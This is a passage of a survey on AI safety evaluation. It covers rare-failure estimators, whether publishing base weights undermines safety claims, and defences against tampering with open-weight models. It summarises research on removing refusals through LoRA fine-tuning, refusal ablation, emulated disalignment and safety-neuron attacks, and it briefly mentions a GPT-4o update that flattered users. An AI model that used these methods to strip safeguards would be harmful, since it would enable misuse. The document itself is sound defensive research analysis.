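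The less safe version doesn't have to be a real pre-safety checkpoint. The method's developers used a copy of Qwen3-4B with its refusals removed, which an outsider can make from the tuned weights alone. They used the method to predict which harmful requests the original model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. It did as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples. But this test measures how well the method ranks requests by risk, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately.

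*Steered importance sampling*, from Angell and colleagues, doesn't need a second model either. It adds a vector to the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then reweights the answers to correct for this. The researchers try different strengths on 10% of the requests and use the best setting for the rest. They can also mix in the original model's probabilities or switch back to it partway through an answer, which keeps the importance weights stable. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, whereas ALE needs only the full output probabilities of both models.

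The last row of the earlier comparison used ALE's amplified models, not activation steering, so it doesn't show which method is better. Steering might produce some of the failures that ALE misses.

Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to produce the failure, with a penalty for moving too far from the original, and reweight its outputs. They tested much rarer events, down to 1 in a billion. For the rarest group, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. Most of these events were a particular token appearing in text from GPT-2 or Gemma-2, because next-token probabilities give an accurate estimate of the true rate. With 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error still averaged a factor of about 16 for rates below 1 in 10 million. The training also needs a smooth measure of how close the model is to failing, which is easy to define for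 a token but hard for something like a deceptive plan.

Other methods sample only from the original model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) gives more of its budget to unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards the failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly modifies existing answers, favouring changes that bring them closer to the rare event. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the second method never produced an event rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

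### Choosing the failure and the prompt

All these estimators need a rule that decides whether a completion is a failure, and the rule may count the wrong thing. In the file-loading task, the failure of interest was loading an untrusted file in a way that lets an attacker run code. The benchmark tested for this by giving the program a malicious file and checking its response. After tuning, every failure in the direct counts was a program that loaded the file safely but mishandled the resulting error. The measured rate of about 1 in 10,000 was therefore the rate of mishandled errors, and the vulnerability itself never appeared in 150,000 samples.

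The methods also can't measure a failure that nobody has thought of. An auditor could first look for candidate failures with amplification in both directions or with Diff Mining, then estimate the rate of each. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead sets an upper limit on the total probability of all failure types that have not yet appeared in testing. A standard estimate of that probability divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of samples. If 15 types have each appeared exactly once in 3,000 sessions, roughly 0.5% of future sessions will show a new type. This approach covers failures that nobody has specified, but it can't measure rates as low as amplification can.

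The rate also depends on the exact prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, with no attempt at a jailbreak. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests accurately predicted the worst case among the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so the 70% probably contained many rewordings of questions that were also in the 30%. Predicting the failure rate on new questions would be harder.

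## Whether releasing base weights weakens safety claims

Suppose a developer estimates that its chat model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts, then publishes the model together with its base version. The estimate is still correct, but anyone who wants a harmful answer can now ask the base model instead. Whether the release weakens the developer's safety claim depends on what the developer claimed.

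### Three safety claims

The weakest claim is that the model *refuses by default*, meaning that it refuses when an ordinary user makes a harmful request in the ordinary way. A developer may also claim that the model *resists deliberate attack*, meaning that it keeps refusing when someone tries to get around its refusals. This claim means little unless the developer says what the attacker can do, because a model may withstand clever prompts but comply after fine-tuning. The strongest claim is that the model *lacks the dangerous ability*, so that it could not give useful help with a biological weapon, for example, even if it never refused.

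| Who has what | Refuses by default | Resists deliberate attack | Lacks the dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions are public | Still true of the tuned model, but people can use the base model instead | Attackers can fine-tune either model, combine them or ignore the tuned one | True of the release only if the base model lacks the ability too |
| Only the base model is public | Still true of the product | Weaker, because attackers can prepare prompts on the base model | Anyone can test the base model, but private tuning may have added or removed abilities |
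| Only the tuned model is public | Unaffected | Attackers have no base model to exploit but can still fine-tune | Has to hold after fine-tuning |
| An insider or appointed auditor has every checkpoint | The auditor can test it at every stage | Outsiders gain nothing unless a checkpoint leaks | The auditor can test it on a helpful-only model |

Publishing a base model never makes the first claim false. It weakens the third claim most when the developer relied on unlearning, because the public base model still has the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

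The damage to the second claim depends on how well the developer has protected the tuned model. Let A(m) be the most dangerous help that an attacker with a fixed budget can get from model m, on a scale from 0 to 1. If both versions are public, the attacker can get

max( A(base), A(tuned), A(pair) ),

where A(pair) is the result of the best attack that uses both. Suppose the three values are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.62. Publishing the base model then adds nothing, because fine-tuning the tuned model already gives the attacker 0.65. Now suppose the developer finds a defence that cuts the tuned model's value to 0.20. Publishing the base model would raise the attacker's best result from 0.20 to at least 0.60. So a base release costs little while defences are poor, and more as they improve.

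### The 2023 argument over Llama 2

Meta published Llama 2 in 2023 both as base models, without safety tuning, and as chat models. Researchers soon showed that the chat models' refusals could be removed cheaply. *unRLHF* describes removing them for under $200 of rented computing. A companion post, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, reports the same for the largest chat model, using a single graphics processor, and urges Meta to reconsider publishing its powerful models. The workshop paper that followed, *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70b* (Lermen and Rogers-Smith, 2024), reports that the fine-tuned model refused about 1% of requests on two benchmarks and kept its general ability on two others.

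Critics objected that Meta had never claimed its models would resist attempts to undo their safety training. In their view, Meta wanted to give ordinary users a well-behaved chat model and let technical users change it as they liked, and it published the base weights to make that easier. Someone who wanted an unrestricted Llama 2 could tune the base model themselves instead of undoing the chat model's safety training.

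Pranav Gade, who defended the work, replied that Meta had held back the 34-billion-parameter model because safety testing was unfinished, which suggests that safety was one of the company's main concerns. Gade added that an unrestricted model made from the base version had seemed less helpful than one made from the chat version, though this impression came from only a handful of conversations.

The critics answered that withholding an untested chat model is consistent with the first claim, since Meta wanted its chat models to be safe as delivered. But Meta also withheld the 34-billion-parameter *base* model. Unfinished testing of a chat model doesn't explain that, because Meta released other base models with no safety tuning.

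The critics were right that the experiments refuted a claim Meta had not clearly made. The experiments still mattered because they showed that the second claim does not follow from the first. Gade's remark about helpfulness is more relevant to base weights. If the chat model is the better starting point for an attacker, publishing the chat weights creates most of the risk, and also publishing the base weights adds little.

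### How much ability refusals hide

FAR.AI built a toolkit to measure what a model can do once its refusals are removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the *safety gap* as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a tuned model and the same model without its safeguards.

They estimate dangerous ability from two separate tests. The first measures how often the model complies with 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons. The second measures its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions about related biology. The toolkit takes the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, so the second test measures knowledge even in a model that would otherwise refuse. The score is the compliance rate multiplied by the accuracy.

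Most of the original Llama 3 chat models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, staying at about 55% for the model with 1 billion parameters and 85% for the one with 405 billion. The score is accuracy multiplied by compliance, so a model with 85% accuracy would go from 0.04 to 0.81 if its compliance rose from 5% to 95%.

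Fine-tuning on 51 harmful answers was enough to remove the safeguards, but it typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. *Refusal ablation* caused almost no such loss. It finds the direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer change its activations along that direction.

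These scores are only a rough guide to real danger. Guessing gives 25% on the multiple-choice test, so a model that knew nothing and always complied would still score 0.25. Compliance and knowledge are also measured with different questions, and a model that can pick the right answer may be unable to guide someone through a laboratory procedure. Comparing the same model with and without refusals is more reliable than the score itself.

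Accuracy stayed the same, so the tuned models had the knowledge all along, and the third claim was false of them whether or not Meta published the base versions. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* notes that FAR.AI designed its toolkit for chat models, so the toolkit doesn't show whether a base model would have scored higher.

### How easily attackers remove the refusals

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, compared base and tuned models. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Two trained the model on harmless data to imitate accidental damage. Six trained it on harmful data in different forms, such as other languages or requests worded like jailbreaks. The last changed the model's internal representations as it ran.

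For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, some results would have been misleading. For example, Qwen3-8B could look very harmful after its knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%, but a model that degraded would be of little use to anyone. Harm scores run from 0 to 1 and reflect whether the answer complies and how specific and convincing it is.

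For every model, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74. The most effective attack, a form of jailbreak-tuning, averaged 0.84, but plain LoRA fine-tuning on harmful answers averaged 0.81, so the more elaborate method adds little. Larger models were no safer. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

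The difference between base and tuned models was small and went in opposite directions in two families. The base version of Qwen3-4B was more harmful than the tuned version, scoring 0.84 versus 0.76 on average over the malicious attacks and 0.89 versus 0.85 under the worst attack. In the Llama 3 family, the tuned versions were usually slightly more harmful. The base and tuned Llama models refused at similar rates after tampering, but the tuned models wrote better answers, much as Gade had suspected.

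Some of the untampered models also fit Gade's impression. The base version of Mistral-7B scored 0.31 and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.64, apparently because the base model was bad at following instructions. An attacker would have preferred the tuned model even before tampering with it.

The tests by Hossain and colleagues are the best available evidence on what base weights add for someone who can fine-tune, and they suggest that the weights add very little. The tests did not cover attacks that combine two models, and only a few used models above 8 billion parameters.

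### The case that joint release adds risk

Zhou and colleagues conclude from their emulated disalignment attack that developers should reconsider open access to language models, even safety-tuned ones. The attack combined base models with their safety-tuned versions to produce more harmful output than the base models alone, and it required no training or harmful data. Releasing both models therefore helps an attacker who can run them but can't fine-tune either. However, fine-tuning a small model now costs so little that few serious attackers are likely to be in this position.

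The argument is stronger for companies that tune a public base model and keep the result private. Attackers can't tamper with the tuned weights to remove refusals, so the base model is the closest substitute they have, and they can use it to prepare prompts in private. They may also want something the base model alone can't give them, such as the product's specialist training or its access to a customer's files. The company often had no say in the base model's release, because another developer published it.

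Developers also cannot recall weights once they are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. The company could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, since people were downloading the weights about 3 million times a month.

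Developers often make several tuned models from one base. Because publishing the base is permanent, people can use it to bypass every later improvement in safety tuning. Attacks invented after its release would also work on it.

### The case that it adds little

If a base model already answers harmful questions, publishing a tuned version beside it gives an attacker at most a more competent assistant. If the tuned weights are public, the attacker can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, as the TamperBench results show, without the base model. Casper and colleagues note that people have already published thousands of open text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, so many attackers won't have to do the fine-tuning themselves.

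Withholding the base model would also hurt defenders. Zhong and Raghunathan's backdoor monitor, for example, became unreliable without the base weights. Outside researchers need both versions to estimate failure rates by amplification or to find out which stage of training introduced a behaviour. Casper and colleagues cite the independent safety research that followed DeepSeek's release of R1 as a broader example of the benefit of openness.

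A public base model can even strengthen a safety claim about pretraining data. If a developer says it removed dangerous biology from that data, outsiders can test the claim on the base model, which hasn't been trained to refuse.

The second case is more convincing for developers who publish tuned weights with today's defences, while the first is more convincing for a private product built on a public base model. The remaining disagreement is about A(pair), the value of attacks that use both models. Researchers could settle much of it by giving attackers the same budget in three conditions, using a current model pair: the base model alone, the tuned model alone, and both. They would need to score the usefulness of the answers as well as compliance, because the tuned model's contribution is competence.

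### Which developers publish base weights

Blankvoort and Dingemanse's index, updated in August 2026, lists the base model behind each of about 120 releases. The table shows the index's entries for some major model families.

| Release | Base model in the index |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E |
| Gemma (Google) | Gemma-3-27B-PT |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | Mistral-Large-3-675B-Base-2512 |
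| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base |
| MiMo (Xiaomi) | MiMo-V2-Flash-Base |
| Seed-OSS (ByteDance) | Seed-OSS-36B-Base |
| Olmo (Allen Institute for AI) | Olmo-3-1125-32B |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Unspecified |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Unspecified |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Unspecified |

Blankvoort and Dingemanse give no base model for 13 of the releases. A base model named in their index is known but not necessarily downloadable, and "unspecified" doesn't prove that the base model is unavailable. Alibaba has published base versions of many Qwen models, several of which Hossain and colleagues tested, but not of Qwen 3 32B. Release practice can differ within a model family, so an auditor has to check each model separately.

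The entry for DeepSeek V3.2 illustrates why the permanence of released weights is a problem. Its base model comes from the previous version, V3.1, so someone who starts from that base avoids any safety tuning that DeepSeek added to V3.2.

OpenAI published only the tuned versions of gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains at length why the company considered the tuned weights safe to publish, but its introduction and account of the safety tests give no reason for keeping the base weights private. Safety, competition and convenience are all possible reasons, and neither section gives evidence for one over the others.

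The card is more informative about the third claim. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology content out of the pretraining data. It concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below its threshold for "High" capability even after the harmful fine-tuning described earlier. It also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the fine-tuned version without harmful fine-tuning.

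Adversarial fine-tuning is the right kind of test for a model with public weights, because it measures what the model can do after an attacker has modified it. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release. But "below High" means only that the model fell short of a threshold OpenAI chose itself, which is weaker than claiming the model lacks the ability.

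### Withholding the base model

Keeping the base model private prevents people from using it directly and makes attacks that use it together with the tuned model harder. Attackers can still fine-tune the tuned weights. They can also imitate the base model, as Jack Morris did with gpt-oss-20b, or recover its weights with Spectral DeTuning if the developer has published enough LoRA versions. Emulated disalignment may also work with a compatible base model from another family.

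This remedy fails once the attacker has the earlier checkpoint, and a developer can't apply it to a base model that is already public. It would be most useful with a tuned model that resisted tampering, since the base model would then be the easiest way to get the dangerous ability.

Withholding base weights from the public would hinder auditors less if developers shared the weights with them privately. Casper and colleagues also discuss staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and watches for misuse. In one version, the developer keeps some of the model's layers on its own server and publishes the rest. They warn that attackers can easily reconstruct the private part when it is small, and that nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to hide.

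### Filtering dangerous material from the training data

If a developer filters a dangerous subject out of the training data from the start of pretraining, every checkpoint lacks that knowledge, including the base model. An attacker who has the base model therefore can't recover the knowledge from it. This makes filtering the most promising remedy for a developer who wants to publish both the base model and the safety-trained model.

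Filtering training data has shown promise for some subjects. Casper and colleagues report that it greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and that some filtered models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. One filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. But another study found the filtering in gpt-oss ineffective, so the results evidently depend on how the filtering is done.

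Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science, and less well for narrow topics and general tendencies such as toxicity. It also can't stop a model from using information that someone supplies. A model that knew nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers put a relevant textbook or scientific paper in its prompt. Casper and colleagues think an ignorant model might be worse at finding such material by itself, as human novices are, but nobody had tested this in large models.

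Hacking is a harder case than biology because the same skills help people write and defend software. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and said it had limited the model's hacking ability. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears of attacks by autonomous AI. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that removing the material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

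The filter removed less than a fifth of the improvement over K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new model as built on the same base as K3, with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If so, most of the new hacking ability came from later training, and a filter on hacking material alone couldn't remove skills the model also learned from ordinary programming.

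The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot had already published the weights of K3, the earlier checkpoint. An attacker gains nothing from them as they stand, because K3 is much worse at hacking than the filtered model. Only Moonshot has the dangerous version, the unfiltered model that scored 90.5%. An attacker with K3.1 Pro's weights, which Moonshot promised to publish by 4 November, might still restore some of the lost ability by training the model on hacking tasks. The earlier checkpoint is therefore not always the more dangerous one, and when post-training creates an ability, the safeguard has to be in the post-training too.

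### Building safety in during pretraining

A developer can rewrite harmful documents instead of deleting them. SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, learned from such rewrites throughout pretraining. Moderately unsafe web pages became safer versions that explain the context, and the worst pages became educational articles and conversations that end in a refusal.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size. They gave both models the same safety tuning, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. SafeLM kept most of its refusals, while SmolLM2 became much more likely to comply with harmful requests. But SafeLM averaged only 27.4% on three tests of general ability.

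The researchers therefore tried to transfer SafeLM's safety without its weakness. They distilled SafeLM into SmolLM2 by having SmolLM2 write replies to safety prompts and training it to match SafeLM's token probabilities along those replies. Subsequent training on mathematics raised the distilled model's attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a model with ordinary safety tuning. The distilled model's general-ability score was 48.2%.

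These tests measure accidental damage from harmless data, so they provide little evidence about the second claim. Casper and colleagues are more sceptical that safeguards can withstand deliberate attack. They cite the SafeLM research as an example of training-data changes that target a tendency, such as refusing, and do not produce durable safeguards. Both judgements could be correct, because a model's tendency to refuse may survive training on mathematics but not training on harmful answers.

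The two versions of this remedy offer different protection when an attacker has the earlier checkpoint. SafeLM's base model was already trained on the rewritten material, so publishing it helps an attacker less than publishing an ordinary base model would. The distilled model was built from SmolLM2, an ordinary base model that is public, so an attacker can use SmolLM2 instead and avoid the added safety without losing anything else.

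### Training models to resist tampering

Developers can also train a model to resist fine-tuning that would remove its refusals. TAR repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses afterward. SEAM adjusts the weights so that a training step that makes the model more harmful also makes it worse at everything else, which leaves the attacker with a useless model.

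Hossain and colleagues tested five models that already had such defences, then applied seven defences to three models themselves. No defence withstood the full set of attacks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the published TAR model lowered the worst harm score by only 0.12, and it scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. The Booster defence cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weak attack, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. But under full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, the harm score was at least 0.82 with every version of Booster.

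Attackers may not need fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) applied refusal ablation to defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives attack success rates on two benchmarks.

| Model | BeaverTails, no attack | BeaverTails, refusal ablation | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
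| Ordinary safety tuning | 13% | 85% | 5% | 97% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 0% | 96% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 4% | 62% |

They tried 96 settings for each request and counted the request as a success if any setting worked, which favours the attacker. But ten settings chosen in advance did nearly as well against SEAM, succeeding on 70% of BeaverTails requests and 96% of AdvBench requests. TAR held up better, but it is unclear by how much. On a third benchmark, HarmBench, the paper gives the attack's success rate against TAR with all 96 settings as 33% in one place and 77% in another.

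Kuo and colleagues explain that these defences suppress refusal-breaking changes without removing what the model learned in pretraining. They added refusal ablation to the defensive training, which lowered the success of these attacks by 10 to 20%, but the model keeps its pretrained knowledge, so other attacks could still exploit it.

Casper and colleagues note that developers often report that their defences resist thousands of fine-tuning steps, but independent testers have usually broken these defences within a few hundred. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

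None of this protects against an attacker who has the earlier checkpoint. TAR and SEAM both harden a copy of an existing model and leave the original without that defence. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is public, so a hardened copy can protect only people who choose to use it. A developer would have to apply the defence before publishing anything from that model family.

### ABS-Align

In November 2026, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, proposed a defence against attacks that disable a small part of the network. Several such attacks work because refusals depend heavily on a few thousand *safety neurons*. Their method, ABS-Align, makes the model learn to refuse without them:

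1. Find the neurons that respond most differently to harmful requests and to closely matched harmless ones.
2. Switch off the most important of these neurons, and train the rest of the model with DPO to prefer safe answers.
3. Switch off more of them at regular intervals and continue the training, until none of the original safety neurons is active.
4. Switch them all back on. The model now has its old refusal mechanism as well as a new one spread over other neurons.

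Removing the neurons gradually matters because a model that loses them all at once is hard to retrain. The researchers needed only 1,000 preference examples and 1,000 others to preserve general ability. They then tested the hardened models with three attacks. Two of these, TwinBreak and NeuroStrike, look for safety neurons and switch them off. The figures are harm scores from 0 to 1, before and after the defence.

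| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

The attackers searched for safety neurons again in each hardened model, so the defence did more than hide the old ones. The defence was trained against TwinBreak's method of finding neurons, so the large improvements against the other two attacks are more impressive. Ordinary jailbreak prompts also became less effective. On Llama-3-8B, their average success rate across ten types fell from 48% to 18%. The hardened models wrongly refused at most 4% of harmless requests that contain alarming words, but this is weaker evidence because the training data included 150 prompts from the same benchmark.

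Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude fine-tuning attacks from their threat model, and the TamperBench results give little reason to expect ABS-Align to stop them. ABS-Align also offers no protection once the attacker has the earlier checkpoint. All four models in the table began as ordinary public chat models, which an attacker can download and whose original safety neurons the attacker can switch off. ABS-Align would help most with a new model whose developer hardened it before release and kept the earlier versions private, and even then only against attackers who can't or don't fine-tune.
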